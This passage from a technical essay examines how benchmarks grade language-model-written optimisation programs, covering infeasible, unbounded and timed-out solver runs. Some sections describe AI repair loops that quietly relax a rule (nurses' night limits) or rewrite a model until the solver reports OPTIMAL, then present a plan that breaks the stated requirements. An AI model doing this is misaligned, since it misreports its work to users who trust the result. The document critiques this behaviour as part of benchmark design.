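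Whether positive slack proves infeasibility depends on the objective. If the model minimises only the total slack, and the solver proves that the total can't reach zero, the original rules conflict. The run doesn't need to finish, since any lower bound above zero is enough. If the objective also includes other costs, positive slack may only mean that breaking a rule was cheaper than following it. Suppose the ward hires a fifth nurse, so that a valid rota exists, and each shift costs 300 in wages while a missing nurse costs 200 in penalties. The cheapest plan is then to leave all fourteen shifts empty. To tell the two cases apart, a grader has to read the slack values and, if any are positive, solve again with the total slack as the only objective.

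### What benchmarks do with these problems

Wang and colleagues object to execution accuracy partly because comparing values doesn't work when the correct answer is that no solution exists. If the data make a problem infeasible, a good model and a bad one can both return no value, so the grader can't tell which is which. ORGEval's graph comparison works the same way whether or not a solution exists.

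ORGEval is based on a broader definition of when one model can stand in for another, which covers every set of data the models might receive, not only the one in the benchmark. Whenever the first model has an optimum, the second must have one too, and there must be a way to translate the first model's optimal solutions into the second's. Whenever the first is infeasible or unbounded, the second must also be infeasible or unbounded. For a single set of data, this last condition is weak enough to let an infeasible model match an unbounded one. The definition is demanding mostly because its conditions must hold for every set of data. Wang and colleagues consider it too hard to check in practice, so they use the stricter graph comparison instead.

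The choice of grader also affects which problems a benchmark can use. Many instances in Bench4Opt, the dataset Wang's team built to go with ORGEval, are infeasible. *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reused Bench4Opt with a grader that compares values, but left out the infeasible instances.

They did the same with their own benchmark, MIPLIB-NL, a set of 223 word problems written from real mixed-integer models in the MIPLIB 2017 library. Eight of the source models are infeasible, and fifteen are open, meaning nobody has proved an optimum. These 23 problems, about a tenth of the benchmark, are in the released dataset but don't count towards the scores, because scoring depends on matching an objective value.

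Infeasible and open instances both lack a number to grade against. The optimal value of an open instance is unknown, a problem that a later section covers, but the correct answer for an infeasible instance is known exactly, and a grader could check for it. MIPLIB-NL already stores the information this requires, because each record has separate fields for the solver's status and the optimal value. IndustryOR has no status field, so infeasibility can only be recorded in the field meant for the optimal value. A general entry there, such as "no solution", would leave a grader unable to tell an infeasible problem from an unbounded one.

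Li, Lu and colleagues validated their word problems by asking language models to rebuild each optimisation model from its description, and accepted a description if one attempt reproduced the original outcome. They judged this test inapplicable to the infeasible and open instances. Most of these belong to a family with a solvable member, so the team solved and verified that member first, then used the same script to generate the infeasible or open one. Experts checked the rest by hand. The team concedes that an infeasible word problem might still differ subtly from its source.

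Without infeasible problems, the scores don't show whether a language model can recognise an impossible request. A system that quietly drops a rule whenever the solver returns INFEASIBLE loses no marks for doing so on the ward problem if that problem isn't in the test. The benchmark's second measure would even penalise correctly reporting that no solution exists, since it counts how many programs run and produce a feasible solution.

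### Faulty model or contradictory problem

Tools that build models for users face the same uncertainty as graders, usually without a reference. *ORPilot* (Xie, 2026), a system that interviews a business user and then writes the optimisation program, separates two causes of an infeasible result. The language model may have made a mistake, such as a wrong bound, which another attempt may fix. Or the user's requirements may conflict, in which case the right response is to tell the user and stop.

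ORPilot doesn't yet make this distinction. If the solver returns an error or finds the model infeasible or unbounded, the system sends the message back to the language model and asks for a revised program, up to a set number of times. Xie reports that most failures disappear within one or two retries. For a contradictory problem, he expects the loop to run out of attempts and report a failure.

Worse, a language model asked often enough to revise the ward's program might raise the limit from three nights per nurse to four. That makes sixteen shifts available, so the solver returns OPTIMAL and ORPilot writes a report on a rota that breaks the ward's rules. ORPilot wouldn't catch this, because it checks nothing further once the solver returns an optimal solution. On the three academic benchmarks that Xie used, most of ORPilot's failures were wrong optimal values that never triggered a retry.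 NL4OPT, at least, can't show how often the loop removes a real contradiction, because Xie skipped its infeasible and unbounded problems.

*ORThought* (2025) describes a loop for logistics problems that accepts an infeasible or unbounded result as a valid place to stop. The loop repairs code that fails to run but leaves the mathematical formulation alone. It would give the right answer for the ward. It would also stop at a model that is infeasible only because the language model reversed an inequality, an error ORPilot would have had a chance to correct.

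Xie proposes a classifier to tell the two causes apart, followed by a step that extracts an IIS and translates it into the user's terms. He thinks no tool of this kind offers such explanations yet, which seems too strong because Ao and colleagues cite OptiChat, an earlier system that uses solver tools to diagnose infeasible models in conversation. Translating the conflict would help with either cause. A manager who reads "two nurses on each of seven nights, four nurses, three nights each" can see at once whether the program describes the ward incorrectly or the ward has too few nurses.

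### Repairs that solve a different problem

ORLoopBench tests whether language models can make such repairs. Ao and colleagues introduced errors into working optimisation models, for instance by reversing an inequality or adding a constraint that contradicts another. They kept a case only if Gurobi found it infeasible, the IIS contained the faulty constraint, and a single known fix restored an optimal solution. The released set has 5,362 cases. In each one, a language model receives the description, the broken code and the current IIS. It can relax, drop or rewrite constraints, and Gurobi solves the problem again after every change.

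On 450 linear programs, an 8-billion-parameter model the team trained for the task reached an optimal status within five repair steps in 95.3% of cases, compared with 92.4% for the best commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The trained model was less successful at naming the conflict, identifying 62.4% of the constraints in the stored conflicts. OpenAI's o4-mini repaired 86.2% of the cases within five steps but identified 47.8% of the constraints, and Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired 70.7% but identified only 19.2%. Some of these low scores may come from models that named a different but valid IIS. Others probably reflect what Ao and colleagues call lucky solutions, where the program becomes feasible but the language model hasn't diagnosed the cause of the infeasibility. Mixed-integer programs were harder to repair. A version trained on them repaired 87.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 71.0%.

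Ao and colleagues also let language models rewrite the whole program instead of editing single constraints, as the modelling system OptiMUS does. GPT-5.4 reached an optimal status in 90% of the mixed-integer cases but kept the correct objective in only 28.2%, so about seven in ten of its feasible programs solved a different problem, which the team calls semantic drift. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an optimal status in 85% of cases and kept the correct objective in 22.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro managed only 3% and 0.8%. A grader that rewarded the change from INFEASIBLE to OPTIMAL would have passed most of GPT-5.4's programs.

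Editing one constraint at a time leaves the objective unchanged, and the team found that it avoids this kind of drift. But the method assumes that the model contains an error to repair. Every case in ORLoopBench began as a feasible model, so optimal is always the correct final status. The same is true of the first phase of *OptiRepair* (2026), the team's earlier system for supply-chain models, which counts a repair as successful once the solver returns OPTIMAL. Neither test includes a problem like the ward, where the model should be left as it is. A system trained only on cases like these might well learn to keep editing such a model until the solver returns a rota.

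### Why a matching status is weak evidence

Suppose a benchmark includes the ward, with "infeasible" as the reference, and passes every candidate that returns the same status. Candidates that print the status would no longer be wrongly rejected, but many wrong models would also pass.

A modelling mistake can easily make a problem infeasible. When Ao and colleagues sabotaged models by reversing an inequality, their simpler method produced infeasibility about 30% of the time, and choosing which constraint to reverse raised this to 95%. If even a fairly crude change works that often, an accidental error will often do the same. A wrong model has little chance, however, of matching a stored value such as 20,305.8 to within one part in a million.

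On a problem that really is infeasible, a candidate can also report the correct status while getting almost everything else wrong. Once its model requires fourteen shifts and has only twelve available, no other constraint can make it feasible. The candidate could leave out the rule about rest days, or maximise the wage bill instead of minimising it, and the status would be the same, since the objective doesn't affect feasibility. A script that prints "infeasible" for every problem would be correct here too, whatever its model contained.

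When the statuses disagree, however, the grader can often find out which is right, because a single feasible solution disproves a claim of infeasibility. If a candidate returns a rota for the ward, a checker can test it against each rule in the reference. It will normally find the rule that the candidate ignored, but if the rota breaks none of them, the reference label is wrong. The reverse test works if the benchmark stores a solution as well as a value. If the reference has a solution but the candidate's model is infeasible, substituting the stored solution into the candidate's constraints shows which ones rule it out.

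Li, Lu and colleagues used this technique to debug their own word problems. For one scheduling model, the rebuilt program gave a lower objective value than the true minimum. They checked its solution against the original constraints, saw which ones it violated, and realised that the description had omitted the recurring time windows in which tasks could run. After they corrected the description, the new program gave too high a value, so they checked the original solution against its constraints and found one that didn't belong.

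When the candidate and the reference both return "infeasible", there is no solution to exchange, but the grader can still compare the conflicts. Suppose a candidate misreads the ward's rule and requires three nurses a night. Its solver might report a conflict between five of the nights and the four nurses' limits, since five nights would need fifteen shifts and only twelve are available. In the reference, the same five nights need only ten shifts, which the nurses can cover, so that conflict disappears. The candidate has therefore given the right answer for the wrong reason. Matching the two sets of constraints is easy for a person, but may be hard for a program if the candidate has named or arranged them differently.

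Changing the data is often simpler. With a fifth nurse, the ward has fifteen shifts available for fourteen places, and a correct model returns a rota. The candidate that requires three nurses a night needs 21 shifts, so it still returns "infeasible". This only works if the benchmark keeps its data separate from the program, as Bench4Opt and MIPLIB-NL do, so that the grader can run the same code on both versions of the data.

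## When the objective has no limit, or the solver cannot say which case holds

Nothing limits how much the lemonade stall can sell, so the correct answer to that exercise is that profit has no maximum. As with the hospital ward, a grader has no optimal value to compare. It can still check the claim with two short lists of numbers. One is a solution that satisfies every constraint, and the other is a direction in which that solution can move forever without violating any constraint while the objective keeps improving.

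### A point and a ray

Two variables are enough to show how this works:

$$\text{maximise } x + y \quad \text{subject to } x - y \le 1, \; x, y \ge 0.$$

The point (0, 0) satisfies every constraint. Adding 1 to both variables leaves $x - y$ at 0 and raises the objective by 2, and this step can be repeated without limit. The direction (1, 1) is therefore an improving ray, and a feasible point together with an improving ray proves that the problem is unbounded.

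For a problem that maximises $c^{\mathsf T}x$ subject to $Ax \le b$ and $x \ge 0$, the certificate is a point $\hat{x}$ and a direction $d$ with

$$A\hat{x} \le b, \;\; \hat{x} \ge 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad Ad \le 0, \;\; d \ge 0, \;\; c^{\mathsf T}d > 0.$$

CGAL's *Linear and Quadratic Programming Solver*, a geometry library manual, demonstrates the same conditions for minimisation in exact arithmetic. A grader should test a candidate's ray against these conditions rather than compare it with a stored ray, because a problem can have many valid rays. In the example, (0, 1) is also valid, but moving along (1, 0) soon violates the first constraint.

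Solvers often supply only the ray. Gurobi warns that its UNBOUNDED status does not show "whether the model has a feasible solution", and IBM's *Unboundedness in CPLEX* gives a similar warning. A user of the modelling language AMPL ran into this problem with a model of three variables and three constraints (Soto, 2014, *Weird behaviour of cplex when solving an unbounded problem*). One constraint was $15a - 2b = 14$, but CPLEX reported the model as unbounded and returned a point at which the left side equals 15. When he solved the same model again, CPLEX returned the same ray with a point that satisfied the constraint.

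Robert Fourer, one of AMPL's designers, explained that the first run used a version of the simplex method that can find a ray before it finds a feasible solution. The second run started from information left by the first and used a version that returns both a ray and a feasible solution.

When JuMP reports DUAL_INFEASIBLE with a certificate, the functions that normally return the solution return the ray instead, and JuMP calculates the objective value from that ray. For the ray (1, 1), a script that prints these values without checking the status would print $x = 1$, $y = 1$ and an objective of 2, which looks like an optimal solution. The 2 is meaningless as an answer, because (10, 10) is an equally good ray and would give 20.

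### Why an infeasible dual leaves two possibilities

The dual of a linear program is the problem of finding multipliers that turn the constraints into an upper bound on the objective. For the carmaker, multiplying the labour constraint by 25 gives $25x + 50y \le 2{,}025$. Revenue is $20x + 50y$, which can't exceed the left side, so revenue is at most 2,025.

The same approach fails for the unbounded example. Multiplying $x - y \le 1$ by some $u \ge 0$ gives $ux - uy \le u$. For the left side to be at least $x + y$ at every allowed point, $u$ and $-u$ would both have to be at least 1, which is impossible. The dual is therefore infeasible.

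A linear program with a finite optimum always has a dual with the same optimum, so an infeasible dual rules out a finite optimum. The original problem may still be either unbounded or infeasible. Adding the constraint $x - y \ge -2$ to the example leaves it unbounded, because the point (0, 0) and the ray (1, 1) both still work. Changing the −2 to 2 makes the problem infeasible, because $x - y$ can't be at most 1 and at least 2. But the dual's constraints stay the same, since the right-hand sides appear only in its objective, and (1, 1) still passes every test for an improving ray.

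JuMP's *Infeasibility certificates* says that most solvers stop once they have proved the dual infeasible, before finding a feasible solution. That is why MathOptInterface calls the status DUAL_INFEASIBLE and not UNBOUNDED.

### Why presolve stops early

Many solvers stop even sooner, during presolve, the stage that simplifies a model before the main algorithm starts. Gurobi distinguishes two kinds of simplification. Primal reductions use only the constraints and never remove a feasible solution. Dual reductions also use the objective, and may remove feasible solutions as long as at least one optimal solution remains. For example, if increasing a variable improves the objective and no constraint prevents it, a dual reduction can set the variable to its upper limit.

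In the unbounded example, $y$ is such a variable, but it has no upper limit. This rules out a finite optimum but doesn't show whether the other constraints allow any solution, so a solver that stops here can only report "infeasible or unbounded".

*The Effect of Preprocessing on Feasibility* (2003), from ILOG, then the maker of CPLEX, says that CPLEX's presolve assumes the user expects a feasible model with a finite optimum. For such models, the reductions save time and the ambiguity between infeasible and unbounded never arises.

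CPLEX User (2025), in *CPXgetray to get the unbounded ray of an infeasible LP*, reported that CPLEX returns the combined status "infeasible or unbounded" for an unbounded linear program when presolve is on, which is the default. The function that retrieves a ray requires the status "unbounded", so it can't be used after such a run. A candidate with a perfect model can therefore fail an exact comparison with "unbounded" because it kept the solver's default settings.

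### Two ways to settle the question

One way to resolve the ambiguity is to switch off the reductions that caused it. Gurobi recommends setting its DualReductions parameter to 0, resetting the model and solving again, which should return either INFEASIBLE or UNBOUNDED. The 2003 CPLEX manual describes a similar parameter, Reduce. With a value of 1, presolve makes only primal reductions, so any contradiction it finds means that the model is infeasible. With a value of 2, it makes only dual reductions and can report "unbounded" directly. An "unbounded" result from either solver guarantees only that there is a ray along which the objective improves without limit, not that the model has a feasible solution.

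The other way is to solve again with the objective set to zero. Every feasible solution is then equally good, so the problem can't be unbounded, and the run tests only whether a solution exists. YALMIP's *Infeasible or unbounded*, part of the documentation for a MATLAB modelling toolbox, recommends this on the grounds that only the objective can make a problem unbounded. In Gurobi it takes three lines:

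```python
if model.Status in (GRB.INF_OR_UNBD, GRB.UNBOUNDED):
    model.setObjective(0)
    model.optimize()
```

If the second run finds a solution, the original problem is unbounded. If it returns INFEASIBLE, the original is infeasible too. If it reaches a time limit without finding a solution, the original's status is still unknown. This method is better for grading because it also produces the feasible point needed for the certificate. But the script has to interpret the second result before printing anything. For the lemonade stall, that result is OPTIMAL with a value of 0, which a grader would take to mean that the best plan is to sell nothing.

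Both methods assume that the first status was right, but numerical problems can make it wrong. In *Documentation problem of paramerter InfUnbdInfo*, Gurobi reported a user's model as "infeasible or unbounded" under one setting and "optimal" under another, until the user fixed a numerical problem in the model. In *Cplex returns unbounded for a boxed lp* (2017), CPLEX reported a problem as unbounded although no variable could exceed 100. The problem's coefficients ranged from 1 to more than four billion, and someone in the thread blamed numerical problems for the result. A linear program whose variables all have finite limits can't be unbounded, so a grader can overrule that status without solving anything.

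### Rays and whole numbers

Gurobi provides rays only for linear models without integer variables. For an integer program, a grader can drop the whole-number requirement and look for a ray of the resulting linear program, called the relaxation. According to the technical note *Recognizing Unbounded Integer Programs*, such a ray proves that the integer program is unbounded, provided that the integer program has a feasible solution and its data are rational.

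An unbounded relaxation with rational data has a ray with rational entries, and multiplying the ray by a common denominator makes every entry whole. *An Algorithmic Theory of Integer Programming* (2019) explains that adding this scaled ray to a whole-number solution gives another with a better objective value, and that the step can be repeated forever.

A ray of the relaxation shows that the integer program is unbounded only if the integer program has a feasible point. For example, the shop that wants to end the day with one screw has the constraint $2x - 2y = 1$. If it maximises $x$, the relaxation is unbounded because it has the feasible point (0.5, 0) and the ray (1, 1), but the integer program is infeasible. The grader therefore needs two runs, one on the relaxation to find a ray and one with a zero objective and the whole-number requirement to find a feasible point.

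The condition on the data rarely matters in practice, because computers normally store irrational numbers as nearby fractions. *On Integer Programs with Irrational Data* (2024) shows that with irrational data the relaxation can be unbounded even though the integer program has only finitely many solutions. For example, if $y = \sqrt{2}\,x$ and both must be non-negative integers, the only solution is (0, 0), so the largest possible $x$ is 0. Once $\sqrt{2}$ is stored as a fraction, the problem has other solutions, the first at $x = 2^{52}$ (about 4.5 quadrillion), and is technically unbounded.

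### How an invented limit produces an optimum

A cautious programmer might add $y \le 1000$ to the two-variable example so that the solver always returns a value. The first constraint then allows $x$ to reach 1,001, and the solver returns "optimal, 2001". With a limit of 10,000 on $y$, it would return 20,001. Both results are correct for the model the solver received, but they depend on a limit that the programmer added and that isn't part of the problem.

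A candidate that uses CP-SAT has to choose limits for its variables. With a maximum of 1,000 on both, the answer is 2,000 instead of 2,001.

A very large limit doesn't reliably avoid the problem, because solvers treat large numbers as infinite. HiGHS's *List of options* gives a default threshold of $10^{20}$ for constraint bounds, which users can lower to $10^{15}$. Rubin (2011), in *my infinity is bigger than your*, found two thresholds in CPLEX 12.2. He maximised $x$ subject to $x \le M$, so the optimum was $M$. With $M = 10^{10}$, CPLEX returned "unbounded" when presolve was on and the correct optimum when it was off. Ed Klotz of IBM told him that presolve is more conservative because it may substitute a variable's limit into other constraints, where a huge number can cause rounding errors. CPLEX treated the limit as infinite in both cases only from $10^{20}$ upwards.

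Some solvers for nonlinear problems use a threshold on the objective instead. Uno, for example, declares a minimisation problem unbounded once the objective falls below $-10^{20}$. This is reasonable evidence of divergence, but it doesn't give a grader a ray to check.

*Addressing numerical issues*, from MOSEK, another solver maker, advises users never to use a very large number in place of infinity, and to avoid huge artificial limits that they don't expect to affect the solution. One commenter on Rubin's post had never seen a serious practical problem where finite limits couldn't be worked out from the business itself, and Klotz agreed that they usually can be. Rubin thought modest effort should always be enough to find them. This is compatible with MOSEK's advice, since a production limit based on the factory's size is information about the problem, while a limit of $10^{10}$ is usually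 chosen without working out what the real limit is.

A limit is legitimate if the word problem states it or the other constraints imply it. The carmaker can't build a 41st SUV with 81 hours of labour, so adding "at most 40 SUVs" to the whole-number version removes no valid plan. Any other limit is harmless only if removing it wouldn't change the optimal value. In a linear program, this is true if the optimal solution lies below the limit, but that test can fail when the variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a shop buys screws in packs of two and wants as many as possible, and its programmer has invented a maximum of three screws. The best plan is to buy two screws, which is below the limit, but the problem is unbounded without the limit.

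Temporary limits can also help find a mistake in an unbounded model. YALMIP's documentation suggests adding large limits to every variable and checking which variables become large. In the lemonade stall example, the number of cups would become large, which points to the missing limit on lemons or customers.

### Grading against an unbounded reference

Suppose the reference for the two-variable example is "unbounded", and the benchmark stores the point (0, 0) and the ray (1, 1) to prove it. A candidate that also returns "unbounded" has the right status, but so would a model that left out the only real constraint, $x - y \le 1$. The grader should run the zero-objective test and then check the candidate's ray against the reference constraints. The model with the missing constraint might return the ray (1, 0), which fails, but it might also return (1, 1) and pass, so this check catches only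 some of the wrong models. Changing the data, as with the ward's fifth nurse, can catch more.

The grader should solve the candidate's model again before counting "infeasible or unbounded" as a match or a mismatch. Accepting the status immediately would let in infeasible models, which reversed inequalities often produce, while rejecting it would penalise candidates for using default settings. The extra run usually takes little compute, but it requires the model itself as well as the printed output, so the benchmark has to make scripts save the model. If the model isn't available, the grader should leave the result ungraded.

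A reply of "infeasible" is wrong if the stored point is feasible. If the benchmark has stored only a solver's "unbounded" status, its maintainers should find a feasible point before rejecting an "infeasible" reply, because the reference model might be infeasible.

An answer of "Optimal, 2001" is harder to grade fairly. The candidate's solution, (1001, 1000), satisfies the reference constraints, so a feasibility checker would pass it. Adding the stored ray gives (1002, 1001), which also satisfies them and has an objective value of 2,003, so 2,001 is not the maximum. The only candidate constraint that excludes the better solution is $y \le 1000$. If the word problem doesn't mention such a limit, the grader should reject the answer, because anyone who relied on it would believe that no better plan existed. The grader should record the error as an invented limit, since the rest of the model is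 correct.

The grader should give a different verdict if the script reports that it added the limit itself and that the objective is otherwise unlimited. A candidate using CP-SAT has no other way to give the right answer. It could solve the model with limits of 1,000 and 10,000 and report that the optimum grew with them. Growth alone doesn't prove unboundedness, since a real constraint might take effect at 50,000, but the grader can remove the declared limits and check that the stored point and ray satisfy the remaining constraints.

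Before applying any of this, the benchmark's maintainers should ask why the reference is unbounded. If the word problem describes a bakery or a factory, the author probably left out a capacity, or the person who wrote the reference model missed one that the text mentions. Rubin wrote that he didn't think unbounded variables made sense in any real-world problem, apart from those in duals. There are exceptions, such as an exercise that tests whether students recognise unboundedness, or a currency-trading model in which inconsistent exchange rates allow unlimited riskless profit.

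The ray helps to tell these apart because it shows which quantities grow without limit. If the text gives a capacity for one of them, the reference model is wrong, and a candidate that returned a finite optimum may have been right. If the text gives no capacity for any of them, the author probably left the limit out by mistake, and a candidate that assumed a sensible maximum has filled the gap. The maintainers should then add the missing limit or remove the problem from the benchmark.

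## When the solver stops at a time limit

Unlike an infeasible or unbounded problem, a problem whose run reaches the time limit usually has an optimum. The solver may already have found it without proving that nothing better exists. Whether the grader receives that solution depends on which program stopped the run.

### The solver's clock and the grader's clock

When the courier's script reached its 300-second solver limit, Gurobi returned control to the script with the incumbent and bound still available. The grader has a separate time limit for the whole program, so that a program that never ends cannot hold up the evaluation. When that limit passes, the grader kills the process, and the incumbent held in its memory is lost. The grader then receives nothing unless the script had already printed or saved its progress.

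*MM-OptBench* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) presents 780 optimisation problems in text and images, such as maps and schedules, and allows each generated program 1,800 seconds. The program must define a function that returns the results, and it fails if the function hasn't returned in time. If it returns in time, the benchmark scores an optimisation problem on whether the returned value matches the reference, whatever the solver status.

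Suppose two candidates contain the same correct model, and both find the best plan after 100 seconds but can't prove it optimal within 1,800 seconds. One sets a solver limit of 1,700 seconds, returns its incumbent and passes. The other sets no limit, so the grader kills it at 1,800 seconds and marks it wrong. The published prompt template doesn't include the grader's time limit, so a language model has no particular reason to add the one line that sets a solver limit.

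A solver limit just below the grader's may still be too long, because the grader's limit covers the whole program and the solver's covers only the time after the script calls the solver. In the EfficientOpt experiments by Li and colleagues, a shift-scheduling program written by Qwen 3.5 122B spent 547.5 seconds building its model and 2.1 seconds solving it. If the solve had been much longer and the script had set a solver limit of 1,500 seconds, a grader with an 1,800-second limit would have killed the program about four minutes before the solver was due to stop.

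Solvers also occasionally overrun their time limits. GAMS, the company behind the modelling system, allows for this in MIPfeas, a 2026 benchmark of how quickly solvers find good solutions. The solver's limit is 600 seconds, a Linux command terminates the process after 730 seconds, and the cluster's job manager ends anything still running after 1,200 seconds.

A benchmark can avoid most of these problems by running the solver itself. EfficientOpt has the language model write a function that builds and returns a Gurobi model, and the evaluation program then supplies the data and runs the solver. This lets a grader set the time limit and read the final status, incumbent and bound directly from the solver, without relying on what the generated script prints.

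### What an unfinished run has already established

Suppose a delivery company's cheapest plan costs 1,000, and the benchmark has a proof of this. Two candidates stop at their solver limits with these results:

| | Incumbent | Bound | Solver gap | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1,004 | 998 | 0.60% | 0.40% |
| Candidate B | 1,000 | 991 | 0.90% | 0 |

For candidate A, the two percentages are

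$$\frac{1004 - 998}{1004} \approx 0.60\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1004 - 1000}{1000} = 0.40\%.$$

The optimum lies between the bound and the incumbent, so the solver gap includes both the incumbent's distance from the optimum and the bound's. Candidate B has a wider gap than candidate A but a better plan, because B's gap comes entirely from a weak bound. A grader that requires an optimal status fails both. A grader that compares objective values passes B and fails A at a tolerance of one part in a million, and passes both at 1%.

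Candidate B's solver hasn't proved that 1,000 is the minimum, but the benchmark already has that proof. The grader only needs to check that the plan is feasible and costs 1,000.

Proof often comes long after discovery, because the bound can't reach 1,000 until the solver has ruled out a cheaper plan in every remaining branch. How long this takes depends partly on how the candidate wrote the model. Li and colleagues give the example of a quantity $x$ between 0 and 6 that must not exceed 2 when a yes-or-no variable $z$ is 1. Either of these constraints will do:

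$$x \le 2 + 8(1 - z) \qquad \text{or} \qquad x \le 2 + 4(1 - z).$$

The two versions allow the same values of $x$ when $z$ is 0 or 1. But when the solver drops the whole-number requirement and tries $z = 0.5$, $x$ can reach 6 in the version with 8 but only 4 in the version with 4. The looser version can therefore give a weaker bound and leave more branches to search, even though the optimum is the same.

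The bound can also show that a model is wrong before the run has finished. Suppose candidate C stops with an incumbent of 1,050 and a bound of 1,010, which means that no plan in its model costs less than 1,010. Since a valid plan costing 1,000 exists, the model must either exclude that plan or overstate its cost, and more time wouldn't help. An incumbent of 980 would also show that the model is wrong, because no valid plan costs less than 1,000. Both tests need only a proven reference and an allowance for rounding. They can't settle candidate A's case, because 1,000 lies between its bound and its incumbent, which is consistent with a correct model and with many wrong ones.

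### Why the same model finishes on one run and not another

Candidate B might have completed its proof in another run, because changes that don't affect the mathematics, such as a new random seed or a different order of constraints, can greatly change a solver's running time. Researchers call this performance variability. *When Solvers Get Moody* (2026) describes an experiment that ran SCIP on one problem 100 times, changing only the seed. The smallest search explored 2,837 branches and the largest 3,794,640, more than 1,300 times as many.

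A solver often has to choose between options that look equally good, and the seed or the order of the rows can decide the choice. *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering* (2026) traces part of this effect to the linear programs solved during branch and bound. Such a program can have several optimal bases, which are different internal descriptions of an optimal solution. They all give the same bound, but the search that follows can depend on which one the solver reaches.

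*To Race or Not to Race?* (2026) cites a talk on the subject that Danna gave at a Columbia University workshop in 2008. *When Solvers Get Moody* summarises a later experiment in which researchers shuffled the rows and columns of each test problem 100 times. Running times varied for every problem, in some cases by several orders of magnitude.

The order of constraints matters for grading because two language models can write the same constraints in different orders. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) reports SCIP's times on the problem neos18 with its constraints in five different orders: 22, 27, 31, 56 and 100 seconds. With a one-minute limit, four of these runs would finish and one would time out, although all five solve the same model. Converting a model from one file format to another can also reorder its constraints, as GAMS notes about its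 own benchmark.

The total number of problems solved within a time limit can hide how much individual results depend on the solver's random seed. *Mixed-integer programming formulations for the quadratic bin packing problem* (2026) tested two formulations with five Gurobi seeds each. With one formulation, Gurobi solved between 385 and 390 problems per seed. But it solved only 376 under every seed and 400 under at least one, so the outcome for 24 problems depended on the seed. With the other formulation, it solved between 406 and 413 per seed, and the outcome for 31 problems depended on the seed. Gurobi solved more problems with the second formulation whichever seeds were compared.

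Hardware, thread count and solver version also matter. GAMS's benchmark gives each solver ten minutes on each of 233 problems from MIPLIB 2017. In April 2026, HiGHS proved optimality for 97 of them. The same version proved 103 in May on a different processor. A newer version proved 107 in September on that processor, then 128 in October on another machine with a cap of 10 threads. Each round ran each problem only once, so chance may explain the smaller differences, but it seems unlikely to explain the 21 extra proofs between September and October, when the solver version didn't change.

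Limiting a run by computation instead of seconds removes one source of variation between runs. Gurobi's WorkLimit parameter stops a run after a set number of work units, so the same model with the same settings on the same hardware should stop at the same point even if other programs slow the machine down. CPLEX and CP-SAT have similar deterministic limits. Li and colleagues note that work units depend on the hardware and solver settings, so they are not fully portable.

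A work limit wouldn't have helped the slowest ordering of neos18, because that run did more computation, exploring about three times as many branches as the fastest. A grader could instead try several seeds and accept the first completed proof. One proof is enough even if all the other runs time out, but each extra run uses more computing time.

### How long benchmarks wait

Li and colleagues describe MM-OptBench's 1,800-second time limit as a grace period for generated programs that are slower than the reference. They argue that a short limit would make it hard to tell modelling errors from inefficient implementation. Half of their reference programs finished within 0.019 seconds and 95% within 8.3 seconds. On those problems, a candidate could take 200 times as long as the reference and still finish in time. The slowest reference, for scheduling jobs on parallel machines, took 344 seconds,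 so a correct candidate would fail if it took more than about five times as long.

This should make false rejections uncommon, but the published results don't show how many occurred. When the team gave six general-purpose models the correct input data directly, 684 of the models' 2,259 failures were runtime failures, a category that combines timeouts with syntax errors and crashes.

EfficientOpt gives a better idea of how many correct programs a shorter limit would fail, because Li and colleagues recorded the solver time of programs that reached proven optima with the right values. For each of the 11 language models, roughly the slowest tenth of these programs took more than 350 seconds. A five-minute limit on the same machine would therefore have failed at least about a tenth of every model's correct programs. A 30-minute limit would have failed at least one correct program from every model,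 and a one-hour limit, which the FrontierOR benchmark uses, would have failed at least one from ten of the eleven. The slowest correct program, by Qwen 3.6 27B, took 7,065 seconds, compared with 15 for the expert reference.

EfficientOpt requires an optimal status, so every timeout counts as a failure. It reports timeouts separately only for five models fine-tuned for optimisation modelling. Of the 2,805 attempts these models made, 159 ended at a time limit. Those timeouts were about 6% of the models' failures, close to the 6.7% reported for MIPLIB-NL.

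The effect is larger than average for one of the better models, the 32-billion-parameter version of SIRL, which had 118 correct answers out of 561 and 77 timeouts. If all 77 runs had already found the optimum, counting them as correct would raise its accuracy from 21.0% to 34.8% and put it ahead of the 32-billion-parameter OptMATH model, which had 137 correct answers and 51 timeouts. Probably far fewer than 77 had found it, since 70 of the 188 SIRL programs that reached an optimal status had the wrong value. The counts don't allow a closer estimate because they combine runs that Gurobi stopped with runs that the evaluation program killed.

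The settings for these five models also made timeouts more likely. Each program had one solver thread, up to ten programs ran at once, and Gurobi had to reach a gap of zero instead of stopping at its usual threshold.

For programs that pass, Li and colleagues measure speed separately from correctness. For each task, they add one second to both the candidate's and the reference's solver times, so that very short times don't dominate, and divide the first by the second. They then take the geometric mean of these ratios. By this measure, the 11 general-purpose models' programs took 1.49 to 2.03 times as long as the expert references, but only 0.46 to 0.66 times as long as conventionally written references.

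The comparison of average running times leaves out runs that time out, rather than counting the time limit as their running time. This avoids making up a measurement, but it makes a language model's programs look faster than they are when the time limit cuts off its slowest correct ones. A program that needs two hours would raise the average if the grader let it finish.

### How contests score unfinished runs

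Solver contests have long had to score runs that end without a proof. The MiniZinc Challenge, an annual contest for constraint solvers, compares solvers in pairs on each problem. A better solution earns more points, a proof of optimality counts in a solver's favour, and running time breaks ties. In the pseudo-Boolean competition, where every variable is 0 or 1, solvers report a proven optimum differently from a solution without proof. The competition also sends a solver a warning signal before killing it, so that the solver can print its best solution.

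The primal integral, which Timo Berthold introduced in 2013, measures how good a solver's incumbent was throughout the run. In the version that GAMS uses for MIPfeas, where every problem is a minimisation, each moment of the run receives a penalty

$$p(t) = \frac{x(t) - x^*}{\max(|x(t)|, |x^*|)},$$

where $x(t)$ is the incumbent's value at time $t$ and $x^*$ is the optimal or best known value. The penalty is 2 while the solver has no solution, and 1 if the incumbent and $x^*$ have opposite signs. The primal integral is the average penalty over the time limit $T$:

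$$P(T) = \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T p(t)\, dt.$$

Suppose a solver has 600 seconds for the delivery problem. It finds nothing for 6 seconds, then holds a plan costing 1,250 until 60 seconds, a plan costing 1,004 until 300 seconds, and the optimal plan after that. The penalties are 2, 0.2, about 0.004 and 0, so

$$P(600) \approx \frac{6 \times 2 + 54 \times 0.2 + 240 \times 0.004}{600} \approx 0.04.$$

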